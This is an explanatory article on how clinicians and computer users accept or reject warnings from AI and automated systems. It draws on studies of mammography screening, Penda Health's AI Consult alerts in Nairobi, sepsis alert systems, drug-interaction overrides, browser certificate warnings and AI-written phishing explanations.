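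Yet recalled women were more likely to have cancer if only the AI had flagged them (22%) than if only one radiologist had (3.4%). Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* calls the AI's figure 85% higher, but it is more than six times as high. For every 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, radiologists recalled 46 and found about ten cancers, compared with 142 recalls and about five cancers for every 1,000 women flagged only by one radiologist.

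According to the trial's original report, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), the two radiologists' flags led to 250 cancer diagnoses. Adding the AI's flags brought the total to 269, so 19 women were diagnosed because radiologists acted on a flag that only the AI had raised.

The cancer rate among the dismissed women was presumably below 22%, because the radiologists would have recalled the women whose marked areas looked most worrying. Most of the AI's flags must have been false. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined several studies and estimated such systems' sensitivity at about 73% and their specificity at about 92%. If six women in 1,000 have cancer, a system like that flags about four of them and about 80 healthy women.

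The radiologists should have dismissed most of the AI's flags, but they may have demanded too much evidence before acting on one. If they had applied the same standard to every flag, the least worrying woman they recalled would have had roughly the same chance of cancer whether the AI or a radiologist had flagged her. The average cancer rates among recalled women, 22% after an AI flag and 3.4% after a radiologist's, suggest a stricter standard for the AI but don't prove it, because an average is a poor measure of the borderline cases. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers also worried about radiologists agreeing with the AI when it was wrong.

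### Alerts after the radiologist has decided

In the PRAIM study, German researchers studied an AI system that gives its warning later, after the radiologist has judged the examination. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose between ordinary viewing software and a viewer with AI. If a radiologist using the AI viewer judged an examination normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion. A conference of radiologists made the final decision on any examination that a reader found suspicious.

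| What happened | Examinations |
|---|---|
| The radiologist saw an alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted it | 1,077 |
| Doctors then recalled the woman | 541 |
| The woman had breast cancer | 204 |

Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, or 52%, and about half of the alerts they accepted did not lead to a recall. Doctors found cancer in 38% of the recalls that did follow, compared with about 15% of recalls in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would have missed the 204 cancers without the alerts, although the other radiologist reading the same examination might have caught some. About 30% of the 204 were an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and might never have caused harm.

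The study could not show whether the 1,156 rejections were right, because that will take two to three years of follow-up. If 3% of those women had cancer, the radiologists missed about 35 cases. But finding them would have meant recalling all 1,156 women, or about 33 for each cancer, while the programme's ordinary recalls found one cancer for every seven women recalled. Many of the rejections could have been reasonable, even if some delayed a cancer diagnosis.

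Some radiologists avoided the alerts altogether. The AI also tagged more than half of all examinations as normal, and these radiologists read the tagged ones quickly in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Alerts could appear only on the rest, so these radiologists missed them, including the correct ones. They may have switched because the AI viewer was inconvenient, not because they distrusted the alerts. For part of the study, the viewer could not enlarge all four images at once, and notes made in one viewer did not display properly in another during conferences.

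The radiologists also overruled the AI when it tagged examinations as "normal". They discussed 8,032 of these examinations at conferences and recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. That is a lot of recalls, about 95 for each cancer found, but all 20 women would have gone home undiagnosed if the radiologists had followed the AI's tags.

With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. They also recalled slightly fewer women. So the alerts helped even though radiologists rejected most of them.

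### Cancers that appeared between screenings

Interval cancers are breast cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result but before the next screening appointment. Researchers can run an AI system on the earlier mammograms to see how many of these cancers it would have flagged. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms and found that it detected 25% of the interval cancers.

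When a woman has cancer, a high AI score counts as a missed warning only if the AI also marked the right place. The score covers the whole examination, and the mark shows the radiologist where to look. If the mark is in the wrong place, the radiologist sees healthy tissue there and has good reason to dismiss the mark.

In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) checked the AI's marks for 46 interval cancers in Norway. The AI gave 27 of them a score of 8 or more out of 10, high enough for a mark to appear. The mark was in the right place for 16 and the wrong place for 11. Three radiologists who knew where each cancer had been also checked whether it was visible at screening.

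| What the radiologists saw afterwards | Cancers | AI marked the right place |
|---|---|---|
| An obvious sign | 8 | 5 |
| A subtle sign that might have justified a recall | 10 | 5 |
| A vague sign that did not justify a recall | 9 | 5 |
| Nothing that justified a recall | 19 | 1 |

Moshina and colleagues treat the ten cancers in the top two rows, 22% of the total, as those that AI could realistically have helped radiologists find at screening. If they had counted every cancer with a high score, the share would have been 59%.

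Two of the women's cases show why the location of the AI's mark matters. A 57-year-old had a visible mass in her left breast in 2018, and the AI gave her mammogram a score of 8 but marked a different spot. Doctors diagnosed an 18-millimetre cancer the next year. A 63-year-old's mammogram scored 10 in 2019, and the AI marked exactly where doctors found an early cancer two years later. Even in hindsight, the radiologists saw nothing there that justified a recall, so they would probably have dismissed the correct warning.

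The researchers ran the AI years after the original readings, so no radiologist dismissed a warning in any of the 46 cases. The radiologists who reviewed the images also knew where the cancer was, which made a faint sign much easier for them to see than for the original readers.

Reviews that examine only cancers also leave out the false alarms. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 119 Swiss interval cancers, using AI scores from 0 to 100 for each whole examination. The AI gave 25% of these mammograms a score of at least 50, but it did the same for 13% of mammograms from women without cancer. In that screening programme, about 18 women in 10,000 had an interval cancer. At those rates, four or five of the 18 would score 50 or more, along with about 1,300 women without cancer, so a radiologist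 could not have known from the scores which few to act on.

Doctors who act on a suspicion do not always find the cancer either. The Swiss figures imply that doctors had already done further tests on ten of the 30 women with scores of 50 or more and found nothing.

The effect in live screening is less certain than the retrospective figures suggest. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers at screening. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI (1.55 versus 1.76 per 1,000 women), but that difference could be due to chance.

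### Accepting wrong advice

Clinicians who resist correct advice in one setting can follow wrong advice in another. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade how suspicious 50 mammograms were, using suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

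The experiment is usually cited as evidence of over-reliance, but the radiologists also rejected correct suggestions. A radiologist who grades 80% of mammograms correctly when every suggestion is correct has rejected one in five suggestions. No group graded the mammograms without suggestions, so the results don't show how many of the mistakes the AI caused.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) did include such a comparison in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The researchers had chosen illnesses that were hard to diagnose. In 140 consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it produced suggestions that the doctors never saw. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

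The hidden suggestions show what the doctors would have concluded anyway.

| AI's suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it, suggestion visible | Matched it, suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Doctors who saw a wrong suggestion made the same error more than half of the time, in 29 cases. But 40% of those who did not see the suggestion also made that error, so seeing it may account for only about eight of the 29 errors, and even that difference could be due to chance. By the same reasoning, seeing a correct suggestion accounts for about 16 of the 73 diagnoses that matched one. The doctors still did not use 16 of the 89 correct suggestions they saw.

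Counting matches may understate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they can also lead a doctor to a different wrong answer. The published counts imply that doctors put the right diagnosis first in 6 of the 51 consultations where they saw a wrong suggestion, compared with 14 of the 47 where it was hidden. The assistant still helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and their list included the right one in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it.

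*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which 59 nurses and nine physicians accepted or rejected an AI's recommendations in 21 written cases. They rejected 16% of the correct recommendations and accepted 50% of the wrong ones, although they learned after each case whether the AI had been right and gave the wrong recommendations lower trust ratings than the correct ones. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true rejection rate may be lower. The participants never recorded a diagnosis of their own, which may help explain why they accepted advice more readily than the endoscopists or dermatologists.

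The assistant helped the Madrid doctors most on hard cases. In the hardest quarter of cases, it raised the share of lists that included the right diagnosis by about 44 percentage points. In the easiest quarter, it lowered the share by about eight points. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because Cusacovich and colleagues classed a case as hard when the unaided doctors in the same study did badly on it. If the contrast holds up, doctors have more reason to keep their own answer on cases that doctors usually get right than on cases they usually miss.

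## Warnings during patient care

Most doctors in the previous section's studies worked from recorded images, written cases or actors. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used AI advice during ordinary visits since 2024, and researchers have studied this use four times. The clinics receive about 400,000 visits a year. Clinical officers, who train for three years plus a supervised year, see most patients and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor.

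### A tool that clinicians had to open

The first version of Penda's tool, AI Consult, was a button in the patient's electronic record that sent the notes, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI language model. The model commented on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians sometimes didn't press the button when a case looked familiar. Skipping it saves time if they know which cases they are likely to get wrong, but a clinician who is confidently mistaken won't see a reason to ask.

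Clinicians who asked an AI for advice often didn't follow it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which a clinician had consulted the AI tool. The panel had safety concerns about the clinician's original notes in 547 visits, most often because of an unsuitable drug. In 118 visits, the clinician removed or reduced the risk after seeing the AI's comments. In 362, the AI gave helpful guidance but the clinician kept to the risky plan.

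The AI also gave harmful advice in 115 visits, and clinicians followed at least part of it in 67 (58%). Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians followed 22% of the beneficial advice. The gap between these rates is probably exaggerated. When the researchers re-examined the advice that reviewers had classed as a major safety concern, most of the problems were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician could count as following that advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually meant changing the plan.

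Clinicians also had some reason for doubt. The AI treated an oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although readings run lower in Nairobi because it is about 1,800 metres above sea level. It once expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". Clinicians said in interviews that they lost confidence in the tool when its advice didn't suit their clinic.

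Any device that clinicians can choose not to use has the same weakness. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* describes a planned British trial of an AI stethoscope that detects a weakly pumping heart, an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation, and heart murmurs. The researchers plan to randomly assign up to 200 general practices either to have the stethoscopes available or to continue with usual care. Clinicians would decide whether to use them, and the researchers would compare how much heart failure each group of practices detects.

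The result therefore depends on both the stethoscope's accuracy and whether clinicians keep using it. Suppose it doubles detection among patients examined with it, but clinicians use it on only one in ten of the patients who might have heart failure. Detection across the practice then rises by only 10%.

### Green, yellow and red alerts

In January 2025, Penda introduced a version of AI Consult that runs automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes one part of the notes and moves on, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

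| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

The clinician makes the final decision even after a red alert. Yellow alerts can also help clinicians find problems they missed. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate, with a suggestion to check his heart. When she did, she heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

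Penda had to adjust the timing and threshold of the alerts several times. In early tests, the software checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse. The software also raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed how the clinics worked, so Penda made the threshold more lenient to avoid alert fatigue.

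Penda tracked the "left in red" rate to see whether clinicians acted on red alerts. When a clinician changes a decision after a red alert, the software checks the notes again, and the alert usually turns yellow or green if the change fixed the problem.

Left in red rate = visits in which the last check of any part of the notes was red ÷ all visits

If 45 of 100 visits produce a red alert and clinicians resolve the problem in 25 of them, 20 visits are left unresolved and the rate is 20%. The software records the data needed to calculate the rate, so Penda could track it weekly without asking experts to review each case.

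The drawback is that an alert the clinician never saw counts the same as one they read and rejected for good reason. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything. If the injection was the right choice, the visit still counted against the clinician.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* checks the colours against the judgment of independent physicians, who rated a sample of visits for clinically meaningful errors.

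| Part of the visit | Errors when the last check was red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

Errors were more common after a red check than after a green one, except for tests, where the colour made no difference. But the physicians found no meaningful error in more than half of the diagnoses left in red. In some of these cases, rejecting the warning was probably reasonable. In others, the rating may have been wrong, since two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error.

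### The 2025 rollout

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda showed the alerts to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software recorded the alerts without displaying them ("shadow mode"), so Penda could calculate a "left in red" rate for both groups. The study reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made little difference. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), clinicians often ignored red alerts because they did not realise how important the alerts were.

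Other causes were unrelated to clinicians' opinion of the AI. The system slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so feedback arrived late. Some clinicians were used to writing up visits afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. The software also sometimes failed to run, or flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

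Penda fixed many of these faults during February and began coaching clinicians in March. Colleagues chosen as "peer champions" explained how they used the tool, and training sessions went through real cases in which a clinician had changed a decision after a red alert. Penda told each clinician their "left in red" rate and how it ranked against their peers', which surprised many of them. It also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit and publicly recognised those who used the tool well.

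The "left in red" rate then fell to about 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who did not. Among the best-performing clinicians, the rate fell from 20% to zero. It rose again among the worst-performing clinicians towards the end of the study, which suggests that coaching did not hold the attention of those who most needed it.

Clinicians who saw the alerts also began to trigger fewer of them. The share of visits in which the first check of any part was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. The clinicians may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or only to write notes in a way that avoided alerts, and the colours alone don't show which.

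The physicians' ratings are better evidence. The 108 physicians rated 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had seen alerts. The table gives the reduction in errors among clinicians with visible alerts, compared with the others.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
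| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The 13% reduction in treatment errors means one fewer visit with an error for every 14 visits. These figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without visible alerts and 49% of visits with them, so most errors remained.

Coaching probably contributed to the increase from 4% to 13%, but the study cannot isolate its effect. Penda was repairing the software and adjusting the thresholds at about the same time, and no group received the improved alerts without coaching. The difference between the two periods is also small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

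Clinicians also spent longer on visits when they could see the alerts, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. At 14 visits for each treatment error avoided, that is about 48 extra minutes per error, although the alerts also reduced other errors in that time. Patients did not report clearly better results. Eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. That difference could be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients did not answer.

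### The two deaths

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the rollout, including two about deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The software recorded several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the patient's clinician was in the shadow mode group, where alerts were hidden by design.

The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician was in the group with visible alerts. The software produced several red alerts recommending that the clinician reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The infant died early in the first month, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen and Penda did not yet track whether clinicians acknowledged alerts.

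*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* describes both deaths as potentially preventable with correct use of the tool. But the young adult's clinician had no alert to act on, and the infant's clinician may not have had one either, so neither death is a confirmed case of a clinician dismissing a correct warning.

The reviewers also knew how the visits had ended. About 40% of visits without visible alerts (more than 7,000) finished with at least one red check, so a red alert alone did not show that the patient with chest pain was exceptional. The content of the alerts was more specific than their colour, and a clinician who read them might have acted, but these two cases don't show how often that would happen.

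### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes a larger test of the alerts' effect on patients' health, which began four days after the rollout ended. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the alerts. They enrolled 9,691 patients and telephoned them three and 14 days after the visit.

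The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the cases without knowing which officers had used the AI.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 means lower odds of treatment failure in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant because the interval includes 1.

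The raw percentages favor the group without AI, but the adjusted result favors the AI group. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics that supplied many AI patients, the raw comparison makes the AI look worse than it is. NPR reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure comes from the adjusted odds, and the actual count was slightly higher with AI.

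Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The result makes such a large benefit unlikely. A smaller benefit is still possible, since the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. If the true reduction were five per 1,000, Penda could avoid about 2,000 failures a year. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

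The trial compared officers who had access to the alerts with officers who did not. Those with access could ignore the alerts, so the trial also did not measure the effect of following them. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool, unlike during the rollout, which included coaching and rankings. Some officers in the comparison group had presumably used the alerts during the rollout and may have remembered what they learned, which would make the groups more alike and any benefit harder to detect.

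The officers with AI produced better records. When the family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a higher rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with AI. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Prescribing for fever hardly differed between the groups. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the other.

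### A thousand red alerts

The same doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases (494 definitely, 424 mostly). They rated it neutral in 40 cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The doctors judged 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified.

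The 71.6% figure covers every response to every reviewed alert, including decisions to follow the advice and alerts with poor advice, so it is not the share of correct warnings that officers rejected. The counts in the trial's flow diagram imply the following breakdown.

| What the officer did | Alerts | Judged justified | Judged unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
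| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

In 487 of the 716 decisions that the reviewers thought unjustified, officers had followed part of the advice. In another 214, or 21% of all 1,000 alerts, they had rejected it outright. Officers rejected the advice in 232 alerts in total. Because only 82 alerts had advice rated below mostly appropriate, between 150 and 232 of these rejections were of mostly or definitely appropriate advice, which is 16% to 25% of the 918 alerts with that rating.

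Partial responses to alerts are hard to classify as under-reliance. Suppose an alert recommends a malaria test, a different antibiotic and a return visit in two days, and the clinician changes only the antibiotic. Whether this was a serious failure depends on how much the patient needed the test and the return visit. The published counts don't distinguish between leaving out an essential step and leaving out a minor one.

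Advice can also be appropriate without being worth the time. Njeri told NPR that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time, although they were seldom wrong. Her team may see five or six patients an hour. An officer who skips a sensible but minor suggestion may be right to do so, even if a reviewer who read only the notes would have followed it. Still, the reviewers thought only 18 of the 232 outright rejections were justified, so lack of time is unlikely to excuse most of them.

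### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill quickly, so ignoring a warning about it could do more harm than ignoring most of the alerts at Penda. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, checks hospital records for signs of sepsis. After an alert, a clinician enters an evaluation and can confirm that the patient has sepsis.

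*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports how clinicians at five hospitals responded to TREWS, a sepsis warning system, over two years. The system produced 31,591 alerts in about 469,000 hospital encounters and flagged 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

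According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients. Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, present this as evidence that acting on alerts reduced deaths.

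Responding quickly may have improved survival, but nobody randomly assigned clinicians to do so. Patients with clear symptoms may be confirmed sooner and may also be more likely to survive. Suppose 1,000 patients have clear symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and another 1,000 have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the clear cases and 40% of the confusing ones, and speed makes no difference to survival. About 13% of the promptly confirmed patients would still die, compared with about 18% of the others.

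| Confirmation | Clear cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within three hours | 800 | 400 | 160 | 13.3% |
| Later or never | 200 | 600 | 140 | 17.5% |

Mortality is 4.2 points lower when clinicians confirm the alert promptly, although confirming an alert does not itself save a patient. Statistical adjustment can correct for recorded differences, such as age or blood pressure, but not for unrecorded ones. Wards that respond quickly may also be better staffed and give better care in general, which would exaggerate the benefit of a prompt response. The comparison could instead understate the benefit if clinicians respond fastest to the patients most likely to die.

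The study also compared patients who had all triggered an alert, so it can't show how many would have died without TREWS. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of AI tools in live use, including the TREWS study. Four reported lower mortality, but three of those were not randomised.

Randomised studies provide firmer evidence that alerts speed up treatment. Taj and colleagues reviewed one in which an alert that also notified a pharmacist reduced the time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3 among 598 emergency patients. Patients in the alert group also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients. The pharmacist may have been as important as the algorithm, because the response to the warning no longer depended on a single busy doctor. *Advances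 in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand in which 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had an AI alert, compared with about 60% under standard care.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, combined studies of electronic and other alerts and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them. Only one of the 22 studies was randomised. Many compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts, and other parts of sepsis care may have improved over the same period.

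A widely used sepsis model from the health records company Epic did much worse in an early outside test. Across 38,455 hospitalisations, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%), and about seven in eight of its alerts were false (a positive predictive value of 12%). A 12% chance of sepsis can still justify a quick check, but staff had good reason to doubt any single alert.

Some of Epic's correct alerts may also have come too late to help. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model was partly picking up signs that clinicians were already worried. Dismissing a correct alert does little harm if the doctor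 has already started treatment.

Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts, though the hospitals and the ways of counting a response differed. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes much of TREWS's higher response rate to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it. Better accuracy is another likely reason. Of the TREWS alerts that clinicians evaluated, 38% proved to be sepsis, which gave them more reason to open the alerts.

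### Drug alerts that doctors override

Hospitals also record how often doctors override warnings about allergies, doses and drug interactions, but the harm depends on how many of those overrides are mistakes. Physicians in the Seoul emergency department overrode 93% of the alerts, and reviewers judged 4.2% of the overrides in the sample from the first section (15 of 355) unjustified. In the sample from the Harvard-affiliated practices, reviewers judged 32% of overrides inappropriate.

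In the hospital study of harm from the third section, inappropriate overrides were followed by 13.8 more potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 overrides than appropriate ones. If the overrides caused the whole difference, which is a generous assumption, and the same rates of harm applied in the Harvard-affiliated practices and in Seoul, doctors would have to reverse about 23 overrides to prevent one event in the practices and about 170 in Seoul. Most of the reversed decisions would have been sound, and some reversals could harm patients, for example by delaying a drug they needed. A hospital therefore needs to know how often its doctors are wrong to override an alert before it makes that alert impossible to override.

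## Security warnings and alert queues

Web and email users see security warnings one at a time, usually while doing something else, and can dismiss them with a click. Analysts at a company's security operations centre are employed to judge alerts, which reach them in a queue. They can also reject a correct alert, or may never get to it.

### Browser warnings

Before a browser opens an encrypted connection, it checks the site's certificate, a digital document used to verify the site's identity. If the certificate has expired or belongs to another site, an attacker may be intercepting the connection, so the browser shows a warning. These checks follow fixed rules and use no AI.

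In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues tested certificate warnings on 100 people in a laboratory. Between 55% and 100% ignored the existing warnings, depending on the browser, according to Computerwoche's *Security certificate warnings don't work, researchers say*. Two new warnings that the researchers designed worked better, but many participants still clicked through them. The researchers suggested that browsers block dangerous connections outright and stop warning about harmless ones.

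Four years later, Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* used data collected by Firefox and Chrome to measure how users responded to more than 25 million real warnings.

| Browser and warning | Share that users clicked past |
|---|---|
| Firefox, malware and phishing | A tenth |
| Chrome, malware and phishing | A quarter |
| Firefox, certificates | A third |
| Chrome, certificates | About two thirds |

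Clicking past a warning is a mistake only if the warning is right, and Herley had argued that nearly all certificate warnings were false. Malware and phishing warnings came from lists of known dangerous sites, so they were more likely to be right, and users heeded them more often. This fits the cry-wolf effect. But false alarms can't be the whole explanation, because Chrome users ignored certificate warnings about twice as often as Firefox users did. The two browsers had different-looking warnings and may have had different kinds of users.

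People who know a site well may wrongly dismiss a warning about it because the site has always been safe before. Hackers sometimes plant malware on legitimate sites, which then stay on the list of dangerous sites until the malware is gone.

Google's researchers then tested new certificate warnings on real Chrome users, because people may behave unnaturally in a laboratory. The design that Chrome adopted made the safe choice a bright button and made the option to continue to the site harder to find. Many more users turned back, but most still did not understand what the warning meant. This design protects people when the warning is right, but it probably also turns them away from harmless sites when the warning is wrong, because it doesn't help them tell the difference.

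### Habituation

People respond less to a signal as it becomes familiar, which psychologists call habituation. Unlike the cry-wolf effect, habituation does not require false alarms, so people can stop noticing even a warning that has always been right.

Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues studied habituation by showing people security warnings in a brain scanner. Activity in areas that process vision fell sharply the second time people saw a warning, and kept falling after that. In a later experiment, they scanned people on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements. Attention to the warnings partly recovered overnight but declined over the week. It declined less when the warnings' appearance varied.

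Lower brain activity does not prove that someone will ignore a warning when it matters, so the researchers ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about what each app could access. People heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings changed appearance.

None of these warnings came from AI. Habituation should still affect AI warnings, because it depends on how often people see similar messages, not on how a system produced them. The click-through rates are less likely to apply to AI warnings, because they depend on how often the warnings are false and how the screen looks. An AI warning can also include an explanation of what is wrong with a particular email.

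### AI warnings about phishing and scams

In *Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?* (2025), 750 people thought they were testing a new email program. Each inbox held 14 emails, two of them phishing. If they clicked a phishing link, a warning told them that an AI system had judged it dangerous and gave a short explanation. The language models Claude and Llama wrote the explanations for four groups, and human experts wrote them for a fifth. The researchers also attached a false warning to one genuine email.

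People clicked past 7.5% of the correct warnings when Claude had described the email's suspicious features (the paper also gives this figure as 8.9%) and 14.6% when Llama had, though the difference could be due to chance. Averaged across the four groups with AI-written explanations, people clicked past about 12% of the correct warnings and 12% of the false ones, so they showed no sign that they could tell which warnings were right.

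Some participants misunderstood the warning. In each group, between 71% and 78% said it meant they should not continue, and most of the others thought it meant only that they should be careful. In several groups, those who took it as an instruction to stop were much less likely to click through. In some groups, people who found the warning familiar were more likely to click through, which fits the research on habituation, but they rated its familiarity only afterwards. The participants were also acting for a fictional office worker and had been told to try the links, so they had less reason to be careful than they would with their own email.

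People rejected fewer correct warnings when judging messages was their main task. The developers of SmishX, an AI agent that investigates suspicious text messages, asked 125 people to judge ten messages before and after reading its verdict and explanation. Five of the messages were phishing, and the agent classified all ten correctly. After reading that a message was phishing, people still called it legitimate in 18 of 625 judgments (2.9%). Some did so because the message matched something in their lives, such as a parcel delivery.

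That figure includes many cases in which people had already spotted the phishing before seeing the verdict. They had initially been wrong about roughly 106 of the 625. They corrected at least 88 of those judgments after seeing the verdict, so relative AI reliance for the phishing messages was at least 83%.

The developers then gave another 50 people a phishing message that the agent wrongly called legitimate. Twenty-four recognised it as phishing at first, but 18 of them (75%) changed their minds after reading the agent's explanation. In the first group, people who had wrongly suspected a legitimate message accepted the agent's correct reassurance at least 72% of the time. People seem to have accepted reassurance about equally often whether it was right or wrong, although only one message tested wrong reassurance.

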